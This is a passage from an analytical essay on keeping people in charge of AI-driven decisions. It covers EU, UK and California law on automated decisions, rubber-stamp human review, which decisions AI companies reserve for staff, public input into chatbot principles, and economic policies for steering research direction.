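The CJEU's ruling did not get the applicant a loan. Her case went back to the German court, which had to determine whether a German statute authorized the scoring. But the CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not a customer invokes it, so in principle an authority can enforce it without waiting for a complaint.

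### What the customer can find out

A customer who wants to contest a score needs to know how it came about. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that heard her case, this information even suggested that she was creditworthy.

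The CJEU confirmed that she had a right to an explanation. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow them. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. This is the counterfactual explanation described earlier, which covers only her own case.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had asked for much more. The agency would have had to let her check the explanation against a list of scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers. Such a list comes closer to revealing a pattern, but it can contain trade secrets or other people's data. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company claiming a trade secret cannot simply refuse and must go to an authority or court,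 which then weighs the interests on both sides.

The remedy was also so slow that few people would pursue it over a phone contract. An Austrian court ruled in the customer's favor in October 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, and the CJEU answered more than five years later.

### A duty to make systems controllable

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates whole systems rather than individual decisions. It applies to "high-risk" uses, which include credit scoring, hiring and marking exams. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and shut it down. A related article requires organizations that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

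A bank could comply with Article 14 by having trained staff who watch the system and can step in, without a person approving every loan. The article requires people to confirm individual results only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two people must normally confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

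A developer that sells the first copy of a scoring system in November 2027, before the deadline, can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting Article 14, as long as the design does not change significantly. It is less clear whether retraining the network every year on new loans, as a bank might do, counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

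The same amendment relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organizations must now support their employees' knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. A separate rule still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) criticize laws for requiring effective oversight without treating it as a skill people have to develop. They want schools and professional training to teach it but have not tested whether such teaching works. The decline in the Polish doctors' unaided performance suggests that overseers who are competent when appointed may not remain so.

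### Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. A lender may now automate a significant decision without relying on one of the article's three exceptions, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell the customer, let her comment on and contest the result, and have a person intervene if she asks. The Act treats a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and organizations judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. A minister can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The change may be small for a refused borrower, since an EU bank can often rely on her consent or the contract to automate the same decision.

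California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to process requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or reduce treatment as not medically necessary. If an insurer's software approves 9,000 of 10,000 requests, its clinicians have to review only the other 1,000. At ten minutes each, that takes 167 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000.

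| Rule | Trigger | What the person must be able to do | Who checks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A fully automated decision with serious effects on someone | Reconsider it on request | Data protection authorities and courts | Human review, compensation, fines of up to €20 million or 4% of revenue |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system on the high-risk list or in certain regulated products | Understand, override and stop the system | National regulators | Orders to fix or withdraw the system, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of revenue |
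| UK Act of 2025 | A serious decision without meaningful human involvement | Reconsider it on request | The data protection regulator and courts | Human review, compensation, fines |
| California's SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or reducing treatment as medically unnecessary | Judge the clinical issues and decide | State insurance regulators | Appeal to independent doctors, penalties |

### How a direction escapes these rules

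An AI agent at a drug company might drop a line of experiments from next month's plan. Under the test in the SCHUFA case, the agent would have made a decision alone, but the decision would not significantly affect any particular person. The same would be true of each of the next thousand experiments it dropped. If all of them concerned rare diseases, patients might miss out on a treatment that was never developed, but no patient could identify a decision about herself.

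The AI Act does not fill this gap, because choosing research topics is not on its high-risk list and it exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. A foundation that ranks proposals does make decisions about individuals, so a rejected applicant might have a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR if no person took part in the decision. Even if she won and her proposal was reconsidered, the ranking could stay the same for everyone else, and a fieldworker who never applied would have no claim.

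Environmental law has dealt with a similar problem. Ireland used to require an environmental assessment of peat extraction only for sites of at least 50 hectares, so extraction at ten 40-hectare sites could strip 400 hectares of bog without one. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, partly because Ireland had set its thresholds without considering the combined effect of small projects.

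A comparable rule for research would need to be triggered by a total. The foundation in the earlier example, whose fieldwork grants dwindled, could require a board vote whenever a type of research loses a third of its share within three years. Even if the board accepted the change, somebody would have decided on it. The rule would still miss shifts between categories that nobody had thought to count.

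### Value choices that look technical

Some of the most important choices come before a system handles any case. Imagine a benefits agency with a model that estimates the probability p that a claim is fraudulent. Let M be the harm of missing a fraud and A the harm of accusing an honest claimant. Accusing does less expected harm than ignoring the claim when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which means when

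p > A / (A + M)

If the agency considers both harms equally bad, it should accuse claimants above a probability of 0.5. If it considers a false accusation nine times as bad as the other harm, the threshold is 0.9. This political judgment appears in the software as a single number, and an engineer might pick 0.5 because it is a common default. An official who reviews the flagged claims may never learn that the threshold could have been set differently.

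Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, addresses the broader problem of government that outsiders cannot follow. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. Caputo argues that as agencies took on more complex problems, courts increasingly checked whether agencies had followed the right procedure instead of whether their decisions were good. The procedures then became burdensome. Changing one number in an air pollution standard took three years and involved 700,000 public comments.

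Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests and successive versions. An update that in effect amends the rule the system applies would require a new public process. Lowering the fraud threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would presumably qualify, even if the written regulations stayed the same. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards.

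Deferring to audits could make the problem of hidden values worse. An audit can show whether the model's probabilities are accurate, but not how bad a false accusation is. If a system has passed its audit, readers may mistake its threshold of 0.5 for a tested result. The dossier would help more if it also recorded who chose the threshold and why.

Caputo expects AI to help courts and the public too, by finding the assumptions an agency's conclusions depend on. This could make a 200-page justification much easier to challenge, but the model would also influence which assumptions people notice. In the farming trial, the agent seldom told analysts why they might choose differently.

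### Decisions that AI companies keep for people

The laws compared here do not reserve a company's research decisions for its staff, so AI companies set their own limits. In 2024, for example, OpenAI said that a committee of its board could delay a model's release over safety concerns. But Pistillo and colleagues find it unclear which decisions companies promise to leave to people no matter how capable AI becomes. They list decisions that such a promise could cover, and each would need to be defined before anyone could tell whether a company had kept its promise.

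| Decision a company could reserve | What it would have to define |
|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | How large, and whether several smaller runs count together |
| Deploying a model | Whether this includes use by the company's own staff and agents |
| Weakening the oversight of agents | Whether adding an exception to a safety filter counts |
| Building on a saved version of a model | Whether this covers short experiments |
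| Shutting down an agent or a training run | Whether an automated monitor may act first |

The third definition matters because filters block only the actions that somebody has defined as risky. Users can change which categories a filter blocks and add exceptions. A company could keep its promise that only people may weaken oversight while its staff gradually weakened it by approving one small exception after another.

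Shutdown is a special case because reserving it for people can make a system less safe. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, an automated monitor could have stopped the run much sooner than people did. Nuclear reactors shut down automatically when instruments detect a dangerous condition, and operators decide when to restart them. An AI company could likewise let monitors pause an agent and require a person to approve its return. False alarms could then halt useful work until somebody was free to look.

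Nearly all of these candidates are decisions to authorize something. A chief scientist who approves a training run may be choosing between the design that agents developed over several months and having nothing to train, like Romer and Rosenthal's approver. To keep people setting the direction as well, a company would have to reserve some earlier decisions for them, such as which lines of research to give computing power and which to close.

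### When the decision becomes a signature

When a rule requires a person to make a decision, that person may simply sign off without reviewing the case. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims that did not match a list of approved tests and diagnoses, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the reporting and said the process helped it pay doctors faster.

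A doctor's decision made in 1.2 seconds would have satisfied a rule that required only a doctor's decision. California's law also requires the doctor to consider the patient's medical history and circumstances. An inspector can check this requirement, and a decision made in 1.2 seconds would fail it because nobody can read a patient's file in that time.

Article 22 can even encourage weak human involvement. If a clerk's approval means a decision is no longer "solely" automated, the prohibition no longer applies, and the customer loses her right to demand human intervention and an explanation. European data protection authorities have advised that a token gesture does not count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The SCHUFA ruling also helps the customer, because a clerk at the bank does not alter how the agency produced the score. The customer cannot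 see how long the clerk spent on her file, but a regulator could ask the bank how much time its staff take and how often they depart from the score, because the GDPR requires organizations to demonstrate compliance.

AI companies have the same difficulty with specialists. Pistillo and colleagues quote a warning from Anthropic that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Pistillo and colleagues also propose tests with deliberately planted flaws, which might reveal this problem where a list of reserved decisions would not.

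A signature still has some value, because the person who signs can be questioned about the decision afterward and may refuse to sign something she considers outrageous. The harm comes when other people take the signature as proof of a judgment that nobody made, and drop other checks because of it.

### Which reserved decisions survive competition

Companies can also shorten the list of decisions they reserve for people, because they can amend their own voluntary policies. Faster agents add to the pressure to shorten the list.

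Reserving a decision for people slows work more when the decision comes up often. If a training run takes 90 days and the chief scientist needs two days to approve it, the project takes about 2% longer. If an agent's experiment takes two hours and also has to wait two days for approval, it takes 25 times as long. A company can keep requiring approval for training runs even in a close race, but it has a strong reason to stop requiring it for experiments.

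Laws can protect a reserved decision from this pressure because they bind competitors as well. But lawmakers also respond to costs. The EU postponed Article 14 for credit scoring by 16 months before it had applied, and Britain replaced a prohibition with safeguards. California moved the other way and reserved for doctors a decision that insurers might have automated.

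## How stakeholders could agree on shared values

Even if a law required a chief scientist to choose every line of research herself, she might choose aims that most people reject. Cantner and Werker therefore want stakeholders to agree on aims and limits that bind whoever makes the choice. Their proposal leaves open which stakeholders take part and what happens if they cannot agree.

### Experts or elected politicians

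Many governments have asked councils of experts to write ethical guidelines for AI. Cantner and Werker object that nobody has given these experts the right to choose values for everyone else. A toxicologist can establish how much of a chemical harms a child, but her training does not equip her to judge how much risk a cheaper product is worth. Cantner and Werker think elected policymakers do have that right, because policymakers represent voters and can bring the stakeholders together. Politicians can also speak for future generations, who cannot negotiate for themselves.

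The guidelines also tend to be too general to use. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt explained why in *AI Ethics – Too Principled to Fail?* (2019), by comparing AI with medicine. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient first. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal penalties for malpractice. Mittelstadt thought AI development lacked all of these, though laws such as the EU's AI Act have begun to introduce penalties. A developer may have to serve an employer, advertisers and users at once. A bank and a civil rights group can both sign a statement that AI should be fair, even if the bank means the same cutoff score for every loan applicant and the civil rights group means equal approval rates across demographic groups. Mittelstadt warned that such principles "hide deep political and normative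 disagreement".

The best defense of expert bodies is that people cannot judge what they do not understand. Buhmann and Fieseler distinguish AI systems that companies keep secret, systems that only experts can follow, and systems that even their developers cannot trace. Disclosure helps with the first kind, but citizens need experts to explain the second. Experts can also spend months on a question and do not face re-election.

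Britain's rules on embryo research show what a good expert body can do. In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended banning researchers from keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilization. People who disagreed about when life begins could still see what this rule allowed. Parliament debated the proposal and made it law in 1990. The experts drafted the rule, and politicians answerable to voters took responsibility for it. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) separates the two roles in a similar way. Its framework for policymakers has one space for setting the procedure, another for arguing about what matters, and a third in which somebody ends the debate and answers for the result.

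This division of labor suits a national health service better than a chatbot with users worldwide. A Kenyan who uses a model built in California cannot vote in California, and Kenya's parliament has little power over the company. Cantner and Werker do not explain which elected government should represent her.

### Responsible research and innovation, applied to a hospital

Cantner and Werker recommend a process called responsible research and innovation, which Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten (2013) reduced to four demands.

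Suppose a hospital wants a neural network to predict which patients will miss their appointments, so it can book two high-risk patients into the same slot. If each has a 40% chance of not coming, the slot is empty 16% of the time instead of 40%. But 36% of the time both patients come and one has to wait. The patients who wait will often work irregular shifts or depend on buses.

- **Anticipation:** the hospital asks before it buys the system who would wait longer and what could go wrong.
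- **Inclusion:** patients take part in the discussion along with managers, doctors and engineers.
- **Reflexivity:** the managers and engineers question their own assumptions, for example that people who miss appointments do not care about their health.
- **Responsiveness:** the hospital changes or abandons the system if the answers call for it.

In *Assessing Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) systems in the digital age*, Werker (2020) turned the approach into a five-step cycle, which Cantner and Werker adopted.

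| Step | What it could mean at the hospital |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify all stakeholders and their values, and give everyone a basic understanding of the technology | List patients and carers as well as staff and the developer, and explain double booking to them |
| 2. Find the important processes, including a way to agree on shared values | Hold meetings, which settle on a limit: no group of patients should wait over 10 minutes longer than another on average |
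| 3. Use data to assess the system by those values, while watching for bias, privacy problems and strategic behavior | Compare waiting times, and find that patients without cars wait 25 minutes longer |
| 4. Find out what helps and what stands in the way | Discover that many of them miss appointments because the first bus arrives too late |
| 5. Feed solutions back into steps 1 and 2 | Offer these patients later slots instead of double booking, then start again |

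When a solution leaves some stakeholders worse off, Werker wants the others to compensate them. For example, a hospital could offer a phone consultation to anyone who has to wait. Developers also have their own reasons to address stakeholders' concerns early. Werker cites a Dutch electronic patient card that failed in parliament because its developers had not dealt with privacy concerns soon enough.

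The second step is the hardest, and the scheme gives the least help with it. Werker writes that values become shared only if the stakeholders eventually agree on them, but she doesn't say what they should do if they never agree. She also notes that stakeholders differ in power and legitimacy. If the talks fail, the hospital's managers can install the system anyway, and patients may have no other hospital nearby.

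Some values conflict even when all the participants mean well. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, arrange common values in a circle, with those that tend to conflict on opposite sides, such as privacy and explainability. To explain why it expected a patient to miss her appointment, the hospital must keep a record of those she missed before, which she might prefer it to delete. Yurrita and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate such conflicts, because engineers alone may not notice them.

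### When AI helps to define its own aims

The scheme relies on data analysis both to discover values and to check whether a system respects them. Cantner and Werker suggest that AI could help collect the values of everyone it affects, which means it would help define the aims it is supposed to serve.

Suppose the hospital has a language model sort 5,000 comments from patients into themes. The model puts 3,000 under "waiting times" and 40, from people who felt the hospital treated them as unreliable, under "other". The participants then spend their meeting on waiting times. Staff could catch this by reading a random sample of 200 comments, but they should expect to see only one or two of the 40. They would do better to read everything the model put under "other".

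The data leave some people out, which is a bigger problem. Patients who gave up on the hospital years ago, for example, left no recent comments. Werker acknowledges that data may underrepresent minorities, powerless groups and future generations, and makes governments responsible for ensuring that somebody represents them.

The European Union made responsible research and innovation part of Horizon 2020, its research program up to 2020, but Myklebust (2020) notes in *Assessing RRI* that it is not part of the successor program. Bryce, Leach and colleagues (2022) argue that the approach must take better account of digital technologies that serve as a base for others. A company that sells a general AI model can hardly list everyone its customers' products will affect, so even the first step becomes difficult.

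### A public constitution for a chatbot

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether members of the public could write the principles for a language model. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran the experiment with Anthropic, which trains Claude on its constitution. A model judges which of two responses better fits a principle, and training then rewards responses like the one chosen. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate such principles more easily than the unexplained choices of paid raters.

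A sample of 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, proposed rules for an AI chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The researchers had screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. After they removed duplicates and requests that a constitution could not fulfill, such as having the AI report crimes, 275 statements remained.

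To choose among the statements, the researchers used software that sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose the groups have 700 and 300 members. A statement backed by all of the larger group and half of the smaller one has 85% approval overall but scores only 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A statement backed by 75% of the larger group and 97% of the smaller one has lower overall approval (82%) but scores 0.75 × 0.97 = 0.73. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

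Either group could block a statement, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* oversimplifies when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But the method protects a minority only if it forms one of the two groups. If disabled people make up a tenth of each group and all oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes easily.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence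 and the other declined to answer.

These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model follows the public's principles, so the results do not establish that it does. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle.

In March 2024, Anthropic said it had added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company made that choice itself and did not adopt the public constitution as a whole.

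### Checking a company's rules against public preferences

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the company's existing rules, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of several difficult requests, and an OpenAI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

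The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of public support than it seems. OpenAI chose the requests. Participants never read the Model Spec, so they were agreeing with one model's interpretation of it. That model was also trained on earlier data about human preferences, which may have made its choices match people's regardless of the rules.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals and reviewed them internally. It adopted some changes to the Model Spec, postponed others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It weighed dangers, such as large-scale political manipulation, that participants had no reason to consider when they judged single responses. However, it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as something the company is still investing in.

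### AI as a mediator and as a representative

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain. In small groups, participants wrote down their views on a political question, and the AI drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse. Participants ranked the drafts and criticized the top one, and the AI revised it. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The groups were also less divided afterward, though no government decision depended on the results.

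Later projects have used AI in other roles. Generative social choice is a method for finding a set of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. If five statements represent a hundred people, any twenty who share a view should find it in one of them, so the minority's view is not lost in a compromise. In 2025 the city government of Washington, D.C., began using a platform called Deliberation.io for public discussions.

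All of these methods need people to contribute in person. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could stand in for them. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, had 746 Americans try three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities in AI policy:

| Procedure | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
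|---|---|
| The person discusses the budget with four AI agents, each playing another citizen | 7.6 |
| An agent interviews the person, then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents | 6.9 |
| One AI system interviews the person and writes the budget alone | 6.1 |

People preferred having a representative to leaving everything to one system, but they liked speaking for themselves best. None of the three procedures involved discussion with other people, and opinion was evenly split when the researchers asked how an agent would compare with such discussion. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

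In a separate experiment with simulated citizens, Anthis and colleagues measured how much closer a representative brings a group's budget to a citizen's preferences. If a citizen wants to divide the budget 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on four equal parts, 20% of the money is in the wrong place for her, so the similarity is 80. On average, citizens' preferences had a similarity of 75 with their own group's budget and 69 with the budgets of groups in which nobody represented them, so representation raised similarity by about 6 points.

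How an agent communicated made a large difference by comparison. The researchers estimated that telling an agent to write 100 words per message instead of 5 added about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of having a representative at all. Agents also had more influence when their citizens told them to be less cooperative. People who know how to instruct an agent would therefore have more influence, at least until everyone else learned to do the same. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone might manipulate such a system. The study was a proof of concept that used hypothetical budgets and did not change any policy.

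### Consensus that comes too easily

Anthis and colleagues used budgets because written policies had produced almost no disagreement. In 1,000 earlier discussions, agents representing simulated citizens had drafted rules for groups of AI agents and agreed at the first opportunity. The rule a citizen most wanted appeared in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but it also appeared 69% of the time in the policy of a group that had never heard from them. More than nine in ten policies required human approval for some kinds of action. Hardly anyone opposes such a requirement until they have to specify which actions need approval.

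A budget reveals disagreement because money for one priority is not available for another. A procedure could do the same with principles by asking people to rank them. Any method of combining the rankings then runs into a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

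- It produces a consistent ranking whatever combination of rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No single person's ranking always becomes the group's.

Majority voting fails the first condition because a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and whoever orders the votes can then pick the winner. A points system avoids such cycles but fails the third condition. Suppose five people at the hospital rank three aims, and each aim gets two points for a first place and one for a second. Three people rank short waits first, equal waits second and full use of doctors' time last. The other two rank equal waits first, doctors' time second and short waits last. Equal waits win by seven points to six. If those two then swap their second and third choices,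 short waits win by eight points to seven, although nobody has changed their ranking of short waits against equal waits.

| Aim | Points before the swap | Points after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Short waits | 6 | 8 |
| Equal waits | 7 | 7 |
| Full use of doctors' time | 2 | 0 |

Short waits now win, although nobody has changed their mind about whether short waits matter more than equal waits. If the two really held the second ranking, they could have won by submitting the first instead.

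Groups can still choose well despite Arrow's theorem. A rule may work for the rankings that people actually have, and people can often live with a rule that sometimes violates one of the theorem's conditions. A group can also avoid ranking, as participants did when they voted separately on each principle for a chatbot. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Under the public constitution, the model should choose the response that is as "unbiased and objective as possible" and also the one that is most friendly. These principles can conflict when a user shares a bad poem, and which one prevails then depends on training rather than on a vote.

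### Persuade, compromise or separate

People who disagree can keep talking until they reach a consensus. Discussion works best when the disagreement rests on a mistake. If doctors believe that patients miss appointments out of carelessness, learning about problems with the bus service may change their minds. Discussion helps less when both sides understand each other but want different things. Continued pressure to agree can then favor whoever has the most time, or lead to a statement so vague that everyone can sign it.

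The philosopher Iason Gabriel has argued that AI developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than for the one true morality. As Huang and colleagues explain his view, people may accept a result they dislike if the procedure gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. This makes compromise possible without consensus, though giving everyone one vote may not be enough. If the same 60% of people win all ten disputes, the other 40% have little reason to call the procedure fair. A fairer compromise might let the minority decide about four of the ten, preferably those it cares about most. The two sides would still have to agree on what counts as a dispute, because a majority could split its own concerns into many small questions to get more decisions its way.

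A developer can also avoid choosing one set of values by offering several systems with different values. OpenAI suggests that it might one day define several sets of default behavior, because no single set will satisfy everybody. This is the best response where the effects fall mainly on the user, since one person can have a blunt chatbot and another a gentle one without either losing anything. It does not work for the hospital, where patients share the same doctors and waiting room. It also does not work for a rule against helping people build weapons, because a single permissive system would defeat the rule's purpose.

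Research priorities are a shared concern, but stakeholders don't have to choose only one. A public funder can give some of its money to projects with large datasets and some to fieldwork without settling which is better. It still has to decide how much each gets, and a fair compromise on that is more realistic than a consensus, since scientists have argued about such priorities for generations.

### Is participation only for show?

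Critics of public consultation often suspect that organizations use it to make their own decisions look legitimate. The chatbot experiments give some grounds for this suspicion, because in both cases the company decided which results to use and participants had no way to object. But a company that wanted only good publicity would have had little reason to publish the data, as OpenAI did, or to admit that it had rejected some proposals.

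The number of proposals an organization adopts is a poor test of whether a consultation influenced its decisions. If it accepts 15 of 20 but had already planned 14 of them, the public changed only one thing. An organization could answer the charge that its consultation was staged by publishing its own plan beforehand, along with a promise about what it will do with the result. Afterward it would list every proposal, explain each rejection, and ask the participants whether the final text reflects what they meant. The charge would fail if the outcome then differed from the plan in ways that required the organization to give something up, such as a profitable feature that the participants opposed.

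Taiwan came closer to this than either company. In March 2024 its digital ministry brought together about 450 randomly selected citizens online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. The participants favored making platforms verify their advertisers' identities, and in July the legislature passed a law that required it. The government may have planned something similar anyway, but the law imposed real duties on large companies, and the citizens' views were on record before the vote.

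An honest procedure can still leave out the most important question, which is what direction AI should take. Participants in the chatbot experiments could influence how a model talks to its users, but nobody asked them whether to build a more powerful one or what research to use it for. Anthis and colleagues came closest to asking about direction. One of their budgets divided money for AI in biological research among developing new treatments, giving scientists more freedom, restricting dangerous uses and holding developers accountable. If a public funder allocated real money according to such a budget, the participants would be helping to decide which research takes place.

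## How policymakers could change the direction

Even if citizens agreed on a budget for AI research, a government would still have to decide when to act on it. Collingridge's dilemma is that the harms of a technology become clear only once it is hard to change, so no moment is ideal. One of his examples in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) was the car. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. By the time smog and congestion were obvious, planners had laid out whole suburbs for drivers.

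AI leaves policymakers less time to act before changing direction becomes difficult. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI went from barely writing a single sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the largest AI developers in only four years. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. ChatGPT came out during that time, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to the draft.

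Collingridge thought control was still possible, and advised decision-makers to prefer technologies that are easy to correct and to keep alternatives available. For example, a funder that always reserves some money for fieldwork can expand that work quickly if AI-based research disappoints, because the people and skills will still be there.

### Paying until the new path sustains itself

If a field has locked in to one direction, a government can pay people to leave it. Cantner and Vannuccini (2018), in *Elements of a Schumpeterian catalytic research and innovation policy*, proposed doing this only temporarily. Like a catalyst starting a chemical reaction, the government supports a new direction until enough people have joined for it to continue unaided, and then withdraws. Cantner and Werker suggest innovative public procurement as one way to attract enough people.

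The earlier example of lock-in shows what such a policy might cost. Modelers value the AI method A at 10 and field observation B at 6, fieldworkers value A at 6 and B at 10, and each adopter makes a method worth 0.5 more to everyone who comes later. If A is ahead by 20 adopters, a modeler must be paid more than 0.5 × 20 + 4 = 14 to choose B. Each newcomer who chooses B reduces A's lead by one and the next modeler's payment by 0.5. The payment reaches zero when B leads by 8, and after one more person adopts B, even modelers choose it without payment, so support can stop.

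A fieldworker would need only a little over 6 at the start. If the government cannot tell the two groups apart, it has to offer everyone the modelers' price. These are the minimum costs:

| A's lead when support begins | First payment | Newcomers paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| 20 | 14 | 28 | 203 |
| 40 | 24 | 48 | 588 |

Doubling A's lead from 20 to 40 nearly triples the cost. Acting at the start is cheap, but that is when a government knows least about which method deserves support.

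A government that stops paying too soon wastes most of the money. If it stops after 11 payments, it has spent 126.5, but A is still ahead by nine and every newcomer chooses A again. If it stops when the methods are level, it has spent 185 and each has an even chance. Spending another 18 after that decides the contest in favour of the other method.

The model assumes that the government knows what each method is worth and how many people use it. If B is actually worse, the policy replaces one lock-in with another, which is why Cantner and Werker say such a policy must be "wary". The owner of A could also respond by cutting A's price or improving it. If improvements raised A's worth to modelers from 10 to 15, B would need a lead of 18 before support could end. Scientists who expect B to win, however, may need less support to join.

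Politics can also keep a government from withdrawing its support. The United States introduced a tax break for ethanol fuel in 1978 and let it expire only at the end of 2011. A government could reduce this risk by publishing in advance the condition for ending support, along with a date when support will end if the new path has not caught on.

Changing direction is also harder for scientists than the model suggests, because they have to learn new methods and find new collaborators. Kyle Myers (2020) studied how researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants on specified topics, and found that it took a substantial amount of money to move a scientist even a short distance from her usual work. Foray (2024), in *The Public Research System and the Issue of Directionality*, calls the expense of changing direction "directional adjustment costs". He recommends flexible,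 low-cost approaches for universities and more directive ones for government laboratories.

### The economic case for steering

Governments need a reason to think they can improve on the direction companies choose. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Daron Acemoglu argues that companies develop whatever promises the most profit, and that this can differ systematically from what benefits society. A company ignores harm to outsiders and prefers products it can sell far above cost. His rough estimates suggest that the gap is large in industrial automation, health care and energy.

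Taxes can add to the distortion. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) calculated that the United States taxed labor at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5%. If these rates worked as simple surcharges, a task that costs $100 before tax with either a worker or software would cost a company $125 with the worker and $105 with the software. The company would choose the software even if it cost up to 19% more than the worker before tax.

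In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask when a government should prefer technologies that raise the demand for workers. Suppose one technology adds 100 to national income, all of it for the owners of companies, and another adds 90, split equally between owners and workers. If the government can redistribute without waste, the first is better, because it can give workers 45 and leave owners 55. But if 30% of the money is lost in redistribution, giving workers 45 costs owners 64 and leaves them 36. The second technology is then better for owners and just as good for workers, as it is whenever the waste exceeds 18%. Korinek and Stiglitz add that if AI eventually makes most labor worth very little, steering technology will help workers much less, and governments will have to rely more on redistribution.

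Officials may not be able to predict which technologies will help workers. In *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb point out that automating one person's skill can create opportunities for others. Navigation software made London taxi drivers' memorized knowledge of the city's streets less valuable, but it let many people without that knowledge drive for a living. This is a good objection to sorting inventions into helpful and harmful ones in advance. It is a weaker objection to removing a tax advantage for software, because officials can do that without predicting which inventions will help workers.

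### What the economic levers have achieved

Government purchasing has already influenced AI, though not always in a direction people would choose. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after political unrest. Companies that won such contracts produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for commercial customers. A health service could also use purchasing to influence AI development, by promising to buy a reliable diagnostic tool for a neglected disease.

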